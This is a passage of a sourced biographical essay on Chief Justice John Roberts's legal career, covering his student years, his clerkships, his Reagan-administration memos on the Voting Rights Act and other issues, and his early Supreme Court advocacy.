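# The legal career of John G. Roberts Jr., from Harvard to Chief Justice of the United States

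## Harvard and two clerkships, 1973 to 1981

John Glover Roberts Jr. (born 27 January 1955) is the seventeenth Chief Justice of the United States, the judge who presides over the Supreme Court and heads the federal court system. He took office on 29 September 2005, after working mostly in Washington as a government lawyer, an advocate and, for two years, an appeals judge. The table's dates come from the Department of Justice's *Résumé*, except for the last row, which comes from an official White House biography, *Chief Justice John G. Roberts, Jr*.

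| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1973–1976 | Student, Harvard College |
| 1976–1979 | Student, Harvard Law School |
| 1979–1980 | Law clerk to Judge Henry Friendly, court of appeals for the Second Circuit (New York) |
| 1980–1981 | Law clerk to Justice William Rehnquist, Supreme Court |
| 1981–1982 | Special Assistant to the Attorney General, Department of Justice |
| 1982–1986 | Associate Counsel to the President, White House Counsel's office |
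| 1986–1989 | Lawyer at Hogan & Hartson, a Washington law firm |
| 1989–1993 | Principal Deputy Solicitor General, Department of Justice |
| 1993–2003 | Partner, Hogan & Hartson |
| 2003–2005 | Judge, D.C. Circuit |
| From 29 September 2005 | Chief Justice of the United States |

The two official accounts differ on Roberts's rank during his first period at Hogan & Hartson. The résumé lists him as an associate, a salaried lawyer below the rank of partner, for the whole period. According to the White House, the firm made him a partner after a year.

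### The courts he worked in

Most federal cases begin in a district court, where a judge, sometimes with a jury, hears witnesses and settles the facts. The loser can go to a court of appeals, the middle tier, where normally three judges review the district court's work for legal error. The D.C. Circuit is the court of appeals in Washington, and it hears many challenges to federal agencies. The Supreme Court is the highest court, and its nine justices choose most of their own cases. The losing party asks for certiorari, the Court's agreement to hear the case, which takes four votes. Judges at every level follow precedent, meaning earlier decisions on the same question. Lower courts must follow the Supreme Court's precedents, which the Court itself can overrule, though it expects a strong reason.

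The federal government appears in many Supreme Court cases. The Solicitor General, a Justice Department official, decides what position the government will take and presents it to the Court.

The President nominates federal judges at all three levels, the Senate must consent, and the judges serve for life. The Yale law professor Judith Resnik told senators in *Testimony of Judith Resnik* (2005) that leaving the choice of life-tenured judges to the two political branches invites open argument about the law whenever a Supreme Court seat falls vacant. Reporters also search the archives when there is a vacancy. Much of the public record of Roberts's student years dates from the summer of 2005, when President George W. Bush nominated him and journalists began telephoning his old roommates. The people who shared their memories were recalling events from thirty years earlier, and most of them liked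 him.

### A historian who chose law

Roberts arrived at Harvard in the autumn of 1973 with enough credit to start as a second-year student, which allowed him to finish in three years. He graduated summa cum laude in history, according to both Harvard Magazine's *Brevia* (2005) and the White House.

Roberts meant to become a history professor. Robert Bush, his roommate for all three years (no relation to the president), recalled that Roberts planned from the start to study European intellectual history and mentioned law only as a possibility. He was still weighing the two in his last year. Adam Guren reported in *Roberts Cut Legal Teeth Early*, an article for the student newspaper, the *Harvard Crimson*, that Bush remembered Roberts turning down a scholarship to Harvard's doctoral programme to go to the law school.

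Roberts's college essays won prizes. The first, on Marxism and Bolshevism, won an award for second-year history students in his first year on campus, but no public copy seems to exist. Two papers from his final year survive in the university archives, and Matthew Continetti read both for the Washington Examiner's *John Roberts's Other Papers* (2005). "The Utopian Conservative", a 29-page paper on Daniel Webster, won the Bowdoin Prize for English composition. Webster was a nineteenth-century Massachusetts senator and one of the great Supreme Court advocates. Roberts argued that Webster's thought was "essentially consistent" despite his many apparent changes of position, and that his public life had one theme, the rights of property. Webster hoped that the variety of the country's economic interests would bind its regions together. In Roberts's account, he failed because the plan needed a society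 free of class and sectional conflict, and America was not such a society in the 1850s or, Roberts added, in the 1970s.

The other paper, his honours thesis, is a 166-page study of the British Liberal Party between 1906 and 1914. Roberts asked whether the party declined because it would not adapt to an electorate with many working-class voters. He found evidence that partly contradicted this explanation, since the Liberals won those votes when they offered reform and lost them when they did not. He gave much of the credit for reform to individual leaders, especially David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, and was reluctant to take his conclusions further.

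Continetti found no clue in either paper to how Roberts would rule as a justice. A decade later, the Washington Examiner's *Judging Roberts* found much more. Roberts had explained Webster's theory that the Constitution came from the people as a whole and was not a compact between states, and the article traced the same idea through his confirmation hearings, speeches and opinions on federal power. The parallel is real, but it is easier to see after reading the opinions, and Roberts could have explained the theory well without holding it.

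Roberts graduated from Harvard Law School in 1979 magna cum laude, one step below the top honour. Some popular biographies place him first in his class, a claim that needs better support. His official biography, written to show him at his best, lists his honours but no rank, and his résumé lists only the degree. The closest thing to a ranking in the press of 2005 is a friend's estimate of his ability. Guren's *Alum Picked as Court Nominee* quotes the friend, a classmate, as saying that nobody became managing editor of the *Harvard Law Review* without being "among the top four or five intellectually in the class".

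The *Law Review* is a scholarly journal run by students, who edit professors' articles and write shorter pieces themselves. As managing editor, Roberts had to get the text into shape and out on time, and he had a reputation for being strict about deadlines. Another editor recalled that he would cover a page with marks during a discussion, erase them all, and then write out from memory, word for word, everything they had agreed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Roberts blends low-key style, high ambition* called the job "craftsman-like". Stephen Galebach, a colleague on the journal, took Roberts's success in it as a sign that he had no strong wish to impose his views on the journal. Galebach may have been right, but the job would have given Roberts few chances to do so anyway.

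Still, Roberts's politics were no secret. People on campus tended to treat conservatives as a joke in those years, according to a *New York Times* article excerpted in History News Network's *Roberts's Harvard Roots*. David Wilkins, a classmate who later taught at the law school, called Roberts "more conservative than the typical Harvard Law student in the 1970s", but added that 90 percent of the school's students in 2005 were too.

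Roberts's own student pieces dealt with two clauses of the Constitution that protect property. The Contract Clause forbids states to pass laws that impair the obligation of contracts. The Takings Clause requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and the difficult question is how far a regulation, such as a zoning rule, can reduce the value of land before the government owes the owner money. The Contract Clause was topical. It had mattered little for decades until the Supreme Court applied it against New Jersey in 1977 and again in June 1978, in *Allied Structural Steel v. Spannaus*, against a Minnesota law that had increased an employer's pension obligations. Roberts had also identified property as a common theme in Webster's career. This shows a continuing interest in the subject but does not establish that he had a settled position on what either clause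 requires.

### A year with Friendly

A law clerk is a recent graduate who works for one judge, usually for a year. In a court of appeals, the clerk starts on a case well before the lawyers appear, reading both sides' written arguments and the trial record and looking up the precedents they rely on. The clerk then writes the judge a memo on the issues that will decide the case and the weaknesses of each side, and the two discuss it. After the three judges hear the lawyers and vote, one of them takes responsibility for the opinion, which explains the result in writing. In many chambers a clerk writes the first draft. Friendly wrote his opinions himself, as Robert Gordon noted in his 2005 Slate essay *Friendly Fire*, so his clerks helped by doing research and debating the cases with him.

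Friendly sat on the Second Circuit from 1959 until his death in 1986, and lawyers with quite different politics considered him about the best judge in the country. According to Fortune's *The story of a jurist's jurist* (2012), Supreme Court opinions cited Friendly more often than any other judge of his time except Learned Hand, who served almost twice as long. The conservative Antonin Scalia and the liberal John Paul Stevens ranked Friendly and Hand as the two best federal judges who never reached the Supreme Court.

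Friendly hired Roberts without an interview, according to Richard Lazarus, a law professor and friend of Roberts who described himself as a liberal. His account appeared in a news report quoted on Daily Kos, a left-wing political site. Lazarus said Friendly did so because the two men had won the same Harvard history prize and held the same position on the *Law Review*. He was wrong about the position, since Friendly had been the journal's president and Roberts its managing editor, but their credentials were similar enough for his point to stand. Reinier Kraakman, who clerked for Friendly alongside Roberts, remembered a bond between the two men.

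### A year with Rehnquist

Supreme Court clerks also help the justices choose cases. Several thousand petitions for certiorari arrive every year. Rehnquist belonged to a group of justices who divided the petitions among their clerks, with one clerk writing a memo on each petition for the whole group. The memo sets out the facts, what the lower court held and why the loser objects. It then addresses the questions that usually decide whether the Court takes a case, which are whether other courts have ruled differently on the same point and whether this case raises it cleanly. It ends with a recommendation. Once the Court has taken a case, the clerk prepares the justice for argument and helps with the opinion. A clerk from the 2005 Term described the role in Princeton University's *Alumni Spotlight* as "somewhere between research assistant and a less-experienced interlocutor".

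Some of Roberts's memos are public because Justice Harry Blackmun, who belonged to the same group, left his papers to the Library of Congress. *New York Times* reporters who read them in July 2005 found the writing "terse, lucid and even elegant", the reasoning heavy on procedural points, and little or nothing about politics. This is weak evidence about his own politics, since a clerk advising several justices of differing views on whether to hear a case had good reason to leave ideology out.

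The *Times* nevertheless ran its story under a headline about Roberts's "conservative rigor", based on other clerks' memories. John Siliciano, who had clerked for Justice Thurgood Marshall, credited him with a coherent view of how courts should relate to legislatures and the federal government to the states. Paul Smith, a clerk to Justice Lewis Powell, thought him "in sync with his justice". In *"Conservative Rigor"?*, the law professor Ann Althouse (2005) asked what the view was, which was a fair question because neither man had given an example. The *Times* had also pointed to *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, decided at the end of that term, in which Rehnquist wrote for the Court, upholding President Carter's hostage deal with Iran and deferring heavily to the executive. But the liberal justices joined that opinion too, as Althouse observed, and only Powell dissented, in part. The case is therefore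 poor evidence of the views in Rehnquist's chambers, and especially of Roberts's own.

Rehnquist had three clerks, Roberts, Dean Colson and Robert Knauss, who shared a 20-by-15-foot room. Colson recalled in CBS News' *Rehnquist And Roberts Shared Bond* that Rehnquist liked to prepare a case by walking around Capitol Hill with a clerk for half an hour and arguing it through. Knauss thought Rehnquist and Roberts were alike in their humour, their reading of history and their turn of phrase.

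Rehnquist's clerks also saw a Court that he thought was badly run. Linda Greenhouse (2005), in *A Court Choice Well Schooled in Chief Justice Job's Pitfalls*, argued that the year taught Roberts how not to be chief justice. She cites a clerk from another chambers who once found Rehnquist and his clerks at a window, laughing at Chief Justice Warren Burger as he directed the placing of the silver for a reception. Rehnquist had a more serious complaint that the justices' private conference wandered under Burger, and he once wrote to Burger afterwards to set down what he believed the justices had decided. Clerks do not attend the conference, so Roberts could only have known of this second-hand. Greenhouse's account of what Roberts learned is plausible, and he later mocked Burger's proposals in his White House memos, but it is still her inference.

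Other writers have drawn stronger conclusions from less evidence. Empirical SCOTUS's *The Ultimate Guide to Supreme Court Clerk Pipelines* says the clerkship foreshadowed the "cautious institutionalism" of Roberts's later career, but the same passage wrongly describes Rehnquist as chief justice in 1980, six years before he took that office. *The Legacy of a Supreme Court Clerkship* correctly counts the two among several pairs of justices and former clerks who ended up in broad ideological agreement. However, most justices of the time hired clerks who already shared their views, and Roberts's college roommate thought his principles "were all established by the time he arrived at college". Rehnquist's clearest effect on Roberts's career was recommending him to the Justice Department in 1981.

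### How much came from Friendly

Lazarus insisted that Friendly, not Rehnquist, was Roberts's model and mentor. Roberts did not choose between them. In the opening statement at his confirmation hearing in September 2005, as CBS News recorded, he named Rehnquist among his "mentors and friends". He said that his debt to others had strengthened his belief that judges should be humble, and then compared judges to umpires. Rehnquist had died little more than a week earlier, so a tribute was to be expected. When the hearings turned to what a judge should be, Roberts cited Friendly as an example.

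The legal historian Brad Snyder's article "The Judicial Genealogy (and Mythology) of John Roberts" (*Ohio State Law Journal*, 2010) traces a line of clerks who became judges and idealised the judges they had served. Louis Brandeis clerked for Horace Gray, Friendly for Brandeis, and Roberts for Friendly. Snyder thinks Roberts mythologised Friendly as the perfect umpire and then, as Chief Justice, had trouble living up to that ideal in several prominent cases. Snyder also concludes that judges influence their clerks' professional habits more than their ideology. The article's abstract is in Legal History Blog's *Snyder on Clerkships from Horace Gray to John Roberts* (2010).

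An exchange of letters is the best evidence on that last point. Friendly had written a well-known article on habeas corpus, the procedure by which federal courts review the convictions of state prisoners, urging federal courts to defer more to state judges. In the Reagan Justice Department, Roberts wrote a memo on the subject, telling a superior that Friendly "would never have forgiven me if I remained mute". He quoted Friendly at length but went further than he had, suggesting that the Constitution protects habeas corpus only in state courts. When Roberts sent Friendly a set of the department's proposals, which cited him in much the same way, Friendly replied with "general approval" but thought that one sweeping provision, which quoted him flatteringly, "goes too far".

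Gordon tells this story in *Slate* to argue that Roberts was unlikely to become another Friendly. (The Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute, also published the essay.) His second example comes from the D.C. Circuit, where Roberts had by then written 49 opinions and quoted Friendly in six, though nothing required him to. One of the six concerned companies accused of overcharging Amtrak, the national passenger railway. Roberts held that the law in question did not cover them, because Amtrak is not the government, and he gave little weight to congressional committee reports that pointed the other way. He quoted Friendly as saying that even a clear purpose must fit "within the permissible limits of the language". In the full sentence, Friendly was arguing for the use of committee reports, saying that a court does well to follow them where they show a clear intent and the words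 can bear it. Judge Merrick Garland, another former Friendly clerk, pointed this out in dissent.

Gordon's broader criticism was that Roberts's record showed very little of Friendly's willingness to follow legal argument to results he disliked. Friendly, a conservative Republican, ordered relief for a convicted murderer in 1972 because he thought precedent required it, and the Supreme Court reversed him.

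The Volokh Conspiracy's *Is John Roberts Another Henry Friendly?*, a post on a blog by law professors, responded to Gordon. It argued that the habeas memo largely followed Friendly and disagreed with him on one question, and that judges in general had grown warier of committee reports since Friendly's day. It also objected to comparing a young political appointee's memos with a judge's opinions, and Roberts's two years on the bench with Friendly's decades. The post concluded that the two men were more likely to be unusually similar than particularly different. The replies about memos and years of service are sound, and Gordon had already conceded both points. The reply about committee reports is weaker, because the general change in judges' attitudes can explain why Roberts distrusted the reports but not why he invoked Friendly against them.

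Other defenders relied on temperament. The New Republic's *Bottoms Up* (2005) described Roberts as a judge who builds upwards from the particular case, and Friendly as the model of such a cautious conservative. Charles Fried (2005), Solicitor General under Reagan, told the Senate that Friendly, like other great judges, came to the bench without a worked-out philosophy. Roberts described himself similarly in 2003, telling senators, "I don't have an overarching, guiding way of reading the Constitution." If Fried is right, Friendly had no doctrine to hand down, but a clerk could learn his way of working. Even so, the resemblance between the two men is weaker evidence of Friendly's influence than it seems, because Friendly picked Roberts, without meeting him, for being so much like himself.

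## Adviser in the Reagan administration, 1981 to 1986

Roberts joined the Justice Department in 1981 as a special assistant to William French Smith, President Reagan's first Attorney General. Late in 1982 he moved to the White House Counsel's office, whose lawyers advise the President and review bills, speeches and appointments. He worked there under Fred Fielding until 1986. In both jobs he mostly wrote memos for a busy superior who made the decisions himself.

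### The work and who decided

The department's divisions sent Smith proposals. A special assistant read them, summarised them in about a page and added advice. The assistant also prepared Smith for meetings and drafted letters, speeches and newspaper articles. One folder listed in the National Archives' *John G. Roberts, Jr* contains memos on organised crime, a union pension fund and parental kidnapping, and a letter to the actor Charlton Heston.

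Roberts could be blunt with his boss. In June 1982 Smith was writing a reply to the Washington Post's coverage of his personal finances and asked Roberts about the new draft. In *Post Op-ed Piece* (1982), Roberts told him that the draft looked defensive and that the Post had done nothing wrong in printing one remark Smith objected to, because the man quoted had made it.

At the White House, much of Roberts's work was commenting on other people's papers. The Office of Management and Budget, which coordinates the administration's position on bills, would send over a department's draft views. Roberts would write Fielding a memo on them, and Fielding would decide on the reply. *Department of Justice Report on Subcommittee Markup of S. 645* (1983) concerns a bill to create an Intercircuit Tribunal, a new court that would settle disagreements among the courts of appeals. Fielding decided to repeat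 the office's "philosophic objection". The tribunal was a favourite project of Chief Justice Burger, who said the Supreme Court had too much work. In another memo, Roberts joked that only justices and schoolchildren take the whole summer off.

Some of Roberts's work was more mundane. In *Mailgram from Arthur H. Distefano, Self-Styled Vice-Chairman of the DNC* (1982), Roberts reminded Fielding that he had ignored Distefano's first letter to avoid encouraging more. Roberts reported that this "did not work" and recommended ignoring the second one too.

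None of these papers was written for publication. After Roberts's nomination in July 2005, senators asked for his government files because he had not been a judge long enough for them to learn much about how he thought. The White House at first refused, according to the legal news site FindLaw. It soon agreed to release the Reagan papers, but not his later files from the Solicitor General's office. The first release listed in the National Archives' *Records Pertaining to John G. Roberts, Jr* is dated 26 July. The Reagan Library released files in August, and the last batch of Justice Department files came out on 14 September, while the Senate committee was questioning him.

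### The fight over Section 2

The papers that drew the most attention concern the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Section 2 of the Act is permanent and bans racial discrimination in voting nationwide. Section 5, a temporary provision, required certain places, mostly in the South, to get federal approval before changing their election rules, a procedure called preclearance. Section 5 needed renewal by 1982, which gave Congress an occasion to reconsider the whole Act.

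Civil rights groups wanted to use the occasion to undo *City of Mobile v. Bolden*, a 1980 case in which the Supreme Court read Section 2 as requiring proof of a discriminatory purpose. The decision halted nearly all Section 2 lawsuits, according to Bunk's *John Roberts's Dream Is Finally Coming True*, an excerpt from a book critical of Roberts. The Legal Defense Fund's *Partial Draft of Brief on The Enactment of Section 2* says witnesses at hearings in the spring and summer of 1981 asked Congress to overrule *Mobile*. Only one member of the House Judiciary Committee expressed doubts about the change. In October the House passed the bill 389 to 24.

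The disagreement was about two legal tests. Under the intent test, a voting practice is unlawful only if officials adopted or kept it in order to discriminate. Under the effects test, it can be unlawful because of its discriminatory results, whatever the officials intended.

Suppose a city has 10,000 voters, of whom 6,000 are white and 4,000 belong to a minority, and everyone votes for all five city council seats. If people vote in racial blocs, the candidates whom white voters prefer win every seat by about 6,000 to 4,000, and the minority elects no one despite having 40 percent of the voters.

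Under the intent test, minority voters who sue must show that the city chose or kept citywide elections to defeat their candidates. They can use the history of the system and the lopsided results as evidence. But if the city set up the system in 1911 to get rid of corrupt ward politicians, and no one can show that it kept the system for a racial reason, they will probably lose. Under the effects test, they can instead prove that bloc voting and citywide seats together keep defeating their candidates, whatever the city's motive. A court could then order the city to elect its council from five districts, and minority voters might form a majority in two of them if they live close together.

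Roberts objected that judges would work backwards from those two seats. If 40 percent of the voters ought to have two members out of five, he argued, a council with none becomes proof of a violation, and the effects test becomes a quota. The House bill had a clause to prevent this, under which a shortfall in minority representation would not break the law by itself, so the strength of his objection depended on whether the clause would work.

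### Roberts's part in it

Voting rights was one of the first subjects Roberts's superiors gave him, according to Bunk. He took to the work, and after three months he wrote to a former mentor, "This is an exciting time to be at the Justice Department." The letter is quoted in History News Network's *Roberts Helped to Shape 80's Civil Rights Debate*. The New York Times article reproduced there describes a "torrent of memorandums", articles drafted for Smith to sign, and angry notes on press cuttings in which an official from another department had departed from the agreed position.

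His superiors were more hesitant. On 22 December 1981, Roberts noted that William Bradford Reynolds, who ran the department's Civil Rights Division, was reluctant to send anything in writing to Congress for fear of attack, but Roberts thought that "something must be done to educate the senators". *Roberts, misjudged*, a Los Angeles Times opinion article defending him, quotes the memo, but the memo also helps his critics because it shows Roberts pressing for a more public campaign than Reynolds wanted.

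A month later, Roberts prepared Smith for a meeting at the White House. In *Talking Points For White House Meeting on Voting Rights Act* (1982), he advised Smith to be positive and aggressive, and to say that the President supported the Act and wanted to extend it as it stood. Roberts argued that an effects test would expose election systems nationwide to lawsuits, though no one had shown nationwide abuses, and that it "could also lead to a quota system in electoral politics". The House bill already had 61 sponsors in the Senate. Roberts told Smith not to be fooled by the number, since several of them had thought they were backing a simple extension, but he was wrong about how the senators would vote.

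On the same day he wrote a more lawyerly memo, *Today's Post editorial* (1982). The Washington Post had argued that before *Mobile* the courts looked at all the circumstances of an election system, and that the House bill would only restore that approach. Roberts replied that the intent test already covered all the circumstances and that plaintiffs did not need a "smoking gun". He said that the two earlier cases the Post relied on did not involve Section 2, and that both depended on purpose anyway. In one of them, *White v. Regester*, the Supreme Court had asked whether Texas was using certain districts "invidiously", which Roberts took to mean deliberately. The argument was respectable, and he could cite a federal appeals court that had read the cases in a similar way before *Mobile*. But the Senate committee that reported the bill read *White* as a case about results.

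In that memo he also wrote that Congress could not alter the constitutional standard, but he conceded that it could change the standard in Section 2, even if doing so separated the statute from its constitutional basis. Later accounts tend to omit this concession.

The draft newspaper article attached to *Voting Rights Act*, a memo of 8 February 1982, is the fullest statement of the administration's case, but it should be attributed to Roberts with care because Reynolds wrote it and Roberts contributed only handwritten edits. Using the example of a town with citywide elections and a 30 percent minority, the draft argues that the protective clause in the House bill would fail whenever anything besides ordinary politics, such as the citywide system itself, had contributed to the shortfall in minority representation. It calls the idea that only black representatives can represent black voters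 "terribly offensive". Roberts's covering note reveals more about his own thinking. Smith wanted a simpler version, but Roberts saw no need to "talk down" to readers any further and thought it mattered more to publish something soon than to keep polishing. Smith would make the final choice.

The administration lost. Senator Bob Dole, a Kansas Republican, arranged a compromise that kept the results language but told courts to consider the "totality of circumstances", the approach the Post had defended, and stated that no group has a right to seats in proportion to its numbers. Reagan signed the law on 29 June 1982. Four years later, in *Thornburg v. Gingles*, the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to prove, among other things, that the minority was large and compact enough to form a district and that white voters usually defeated its candidates. A shortfall in seats was therefore never enough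 to prove a violation, and Roberts's prediction was wrong in that respect. His defenders answer that courts later ordered districts drawn around race, which is much of what he had warned against.

In September Roberts advised Smith on whether to join a lawsuit by Black and Hispanic residents of Chicago over a redrawn map of city council districts. Reynolds wanted the department to join. In *Attorney General Certification to Authorize Intervention in Voting Rights Cases* (1982), Roberts told Smith that Section 2, under the new law, no longer required proof of intent, though Reynolds believed there was intent in Chicago. Roberts recommended joining, partly because the department could help give meaning to the "vague terms" of the new section and steer courts away from the outcomes it had argued against. Kenneth Starr, Smith's chief aide, added a note calling Roberts's one-page memo an apt summary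 and recommending that Smith sign.

Both sides can cite the memo. Roberts accepted a defeat and backed a suit by minority voters, but he also saw the suit as a chance to regain through interpretation some of what the administration had lost in Congress. Other officials kept trying to do so after he left the department. In its draft, the Legal Defense Fund complains that in the Chicago litigation the Solicitor General urged the courts to give more weight to the views of Senator Orrin Hatch, a leading opponent of the results test.

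### Assigned arguments and volunteered opinions

On other subjects it is sometimes possible to tell whether Roberts was arguing a case he had been given or offering his own opinion.

The clearest assignment concerned Congress's power to take cases away from the courts. Conservatives in Congress, angry about decisions on abortion, school prayer and busing (sending children to schools outside their neighbourhoods for racial integration), had introduced bills to stop the Supreme Court from hearing such cases. The Constitution gives the Court its appellate jurisdiction with "such exceptions" as Congress makes, and lawyers disagreed about how large an exception could be. In December 1981 the department had no position. When the American Bar Association asked for Smith's views on a book of essays on judicial reform, Roberts proposed, in *ABA Inquiry Concerning AG's Views on Weyerich's "A Blueprint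 for Judicial Reform"* (1981), that the department keep "as low a profile on this as possible".

He later wrote a long memo defending the power of Congress to pass such bills. According to the copy in the Justice Department files, Starr had recommended a memo that "marshals arguments in favor". Theodore Olson, head of the office that writes the department's formal legal opinions, argued the other side and persuaded Smith. The department told Congress that it could not intrude on the Supreme Court's core functions, and that if judges overreached, the remedy was to argue against them in court. The Center for American Progress acknowledges that Roberts was assigned to argue one side, but finds it hard to read the memo as anything except his own enthusiastic view, given how unhappy he was with Olson's position. His unhappiness is real evidence that he held that view, but the memo itself adds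 little, since a capable lawyer told to collect the arguments for one side would have produced much the same thing.

Roberts received another assignment in February 1982, when Smith was due to speak to conservative groups. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *John Roberts Internal Memo on the Role of the Courts and DOJ*, Roberts had to suggest answers to complaints from the right that the department was not conservative enough.

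His reaction to *Plyler v. Doe* looks much more like a personal opinion. On 15 June 1982 the Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that Texas could not let school districts turn away children in the country illegally. That day Roberts and a colleague, Carolyn Kuhl, wrote to Smith that Texas's briefs had been "quite poor" and that support from the Solicitor General might have changed the result, according to The Washington Times (2005). The department had chosen not to support Texas and the case was over, so Roberts had no official position left to defend. Three months earlier he had advised Smith that it made "eminent sense" to seek permanent laws against busing and employment quotas, according to History News Network's *Roberts Memo Urged Laws Prohibiting Busing, Quotas*.

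Roberts also wrote memos about Title IX, the 1972 law against sex discrimination in education. The law applies to any "program or activity" that receives federal money, but it doesn't specify whether a grant to one part of a college brings the whole college under the law. Roberts's *Department of Education Proposal to Amend Definition of "Federal Financial Assistance"* (1981) briefed Smith on another department's plan to change what counted as federal money. In July 1982 a judge in a case about the University of Richmond strictly limited the government's power to enforce Title IX, and the administration chose not to appeal, a decision Roberts supported. Mirga (1982), writing in Education Week, called this a significant turn away from the policy of earlier administrations.

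By July 1985 Roberts was giving Fielding his own opinion on the same question. The New York Sun's *Memo at Reagan Library Sheds Light on Roberts's Civil Rights Views* reports that he argued for a narrower reading of the anti-discrimination laws, then advised the White House not to adopt it for political reasons. Since he was advising his client against making the argument, it can't be attributed to the client.

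In two White House memos from 1983, Roberts also went beyond what his job required. In one, about a proposed constitutional amendment to end life tenure for federal judges, he saw much merit in a single fixed term of about fifteen years. In the other, he told Fielding that the time was right to reconsider independent agencies, which he regarded as a constitutional anomaly. At that time, the President could dismiss members of agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission only for a reason set out in law, such as neglect of duty.

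### Staff lawyer or author of a programme

Senator Edward Kennedy pressed Roberts on the Section 2 memos at Roberts's confirmation hearing in September 2005. Roberts answered that he had been a "26-year-old staff lawyer" in his first job after his clerkships and had not shaped administration policy. He said that Smith had shaped it and that it was Reagan's policy. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Confirmation Hearing on the Nomination of John G. Roberts, Jr* (2005) records the exchange.

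The documents support much of this. Smith signed a letter arguing that nothing in the House hearings justified a "dramatic amendment" of Section 2, so the position was official. It also had support outside the department. The Heritage Foundation's *The Voting Rights Act*, published while the bill was before the Senate, went further and called the amendment unconstitutional. Even the quota warning may not have started with Roberts. Reader Supported News' *John Roberts's Dream Is Finally Coming True*, a repost of the book excerpt, claims that Reagan "channeled Roberts" when he spoke of quotas at his news conference at the end of 1981. But according to the same excerpt, Roberts wrote the matching memo after the news conference, and in his January talking points he cited the President as his authority. The two men agreed, but it is hard to say who influenced whom.

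His defenders also thought the press had misdescribed the policy. National Review's *Media Distortions of Roberts's Executive-Branch Record* objected to a Washington Post report that the administration's bill would have "narrowed" the Act, when Reagan wanted to extend it unchanged. The objection was correct about the text, but in practice an unchanged Section 2 meant Section 2 as *Mobile* had left it, which civil rights lawyers considered close to useless. A speaker for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund explained on Democracy Now! that a judge would often have to find that white officials, sometimes long ago, had meant to discriminate. The Los Angeles Times article cited a 2001 survey in which large majorities of white, Latino and black respondents said race should not be a factor in drawing congressional districts, but the survey did not ask whether a voter should have to prove intent.

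Although Smith assigned Roberts the subject, critics can still point to how he handled it. Roberts wanted a more vocal campaign than Reynolds did. In a line quoted by Balls & Strikes, a site critical of the Court, he wrote that violations of Section 2 should not be "too easy to prove" because they allowed federal judges to interfere so deeply in local government. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Roberts on Voting Rights Act* told the public in 2005 to judge him by what he had done. Critics can now also cite two decisions of the Court he leads.

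In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), Roberts wrote the majority opinion that ended preclearance in practice by striking down the formula that decided which places needed it. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided on 29 April 2026, he joined Justice Samuel Alito's opinion in a 6–3 ruling that sharply weakened Section 2. The reporter Adam Liptak, quoted in Political Wire's *Chief Justice Roberts Played the Long Game* (2026), called *Callais* a testament to Roberts's patience and traced it to the failed effort of 1982. In *This Is All John Roberts' Fault*, Levy and Berman (2026) put *Shelby County* at the centre of their argument that Roberts has consistently undermined democracy while passing for a moderate. The Brennan Center's *Chief Justice Roberts's Vendetta Against the Voting Rights Act* (2026), written before *Callais*, also begins its account in the early 1980s.

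*Shelby County* fits this account less well than critics suggest. The case concerned preclearance, which the administration proposed in 1982 to renew for ten years, and Roberts's talking points presented the Act as a success that nobody should tamper with. Reynolds's draft article, which Roberts edited, did observe that the problem of voting abuses in 1982 was "certainly not what it was in 1965", and Roberts emphasized similar progress in 2013. But the draft used progress as a reason not to expand the Act, while *Shelby County* used it as a reason to disable part of it. An opinion article quoted on Election Law Blog cited Roberts's early description of the effects test as "constitutionally suspect" and concluded that he could not be counted on to uphold a renewed Section 5. That forecast was right, although the four justices who voted with him had not written those memos.

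*Callais* is closer to the old dispute because it concerns Section 2 itself. Just Security's *Bang, Bang, Bang* criticizes the decision on the ground that the Constitution lets Congress do more than repeat the Constitution's own ban on discrimination. In 1982 Roberts accepted that Congress could set a different standard in Section 2 but doubted that doing so was wise. His dislike of the results test has plainly lasted. It is less clear whether he was already looking for a way to undo it, and the Chicago memo is the only early document that comes close to showing that he was.

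Roberts's early views match his later rulings more closely on independent agencies. On 29 June 2026 the Court voted six to three to uphold President Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that the ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect such officials. Roberts wrote the opinion. "If anything more is left of Humphrey's, we overrule it," he said (quoted in Schonfeld, *Supreme Court strengthens Trump's firing power at independent agencies*, 2026). The ruling affects roughly two dozen agencies but not the governors of the Federal Reserve, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Supreme Court backs Trump purge of regulatory agencies* (2026). Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, accused the majority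 of dropping "any pretense of judicial modesty". Pamela Karlan, a Stanford law professor, told The New York Times' *In Tumultuous Term, Chief Justice Roberts Took Charge of Unruly Supreme Court* (2026) that Roberts had achieved longstanding goals on both voting rights and executive power. The early evidence on executive power is shorter but better, because in 1983 he was telling Fielding what he himself thought.

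## Advocate before the Supreme Court, 1986 to 2003

Roberts left the White House in 1986 for Hogan & Hartson, where he worked for E. Barrett Prettyman Jr., a liberal Democrat and one of the leading Supreme Court advocates of the time. He stayed at the firm until 2003, apart from his years in the Solicitor General's office. His practice was unusually narrow. Grunwald (2005), in *Roberts Cultivated An Audience With Justices for Years*, counted about two dozen Supreme Court specialists among a million American lawyers, and noted that Roberts had never filed a lawsuit or addressed a jury. By the time a case reached him, other lawyers had done that work and the lower courts had settled the facts, usually leaving one question of law.

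### Preparing a case

The losing side must show in its petition for certiorari that the question matters beyond the two parties, and the winner normally files a response urging the Court not to hear the case. If the Court takes it, the petitioner files a full brief, the other side (the respondent) answers, and the petitioner replies. Outsiders can add amicus briefs. Some weeks later each side gets half an hour to argue in court, and the justices vote within days.

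Roberts copied two of Prettyman's habits. He read every page of the trial record himself, and he carried a legal pad everywhere to write down questions the justices might ask. His colleague Gregory Garre told the Associated Press that for each question, Roberts then worked out an answer that another justice could not pick apart. Benac (2005), in *John Roberts' Style*, reports that Roberts held three or four moot courts before each appearance. These are practice arguments in which other lawyers play the justices and try to find the weak points. Roberts also wrote the few main points of his case on index cards, memorised them and shuffled the cards, so that he could move from any point to any other.

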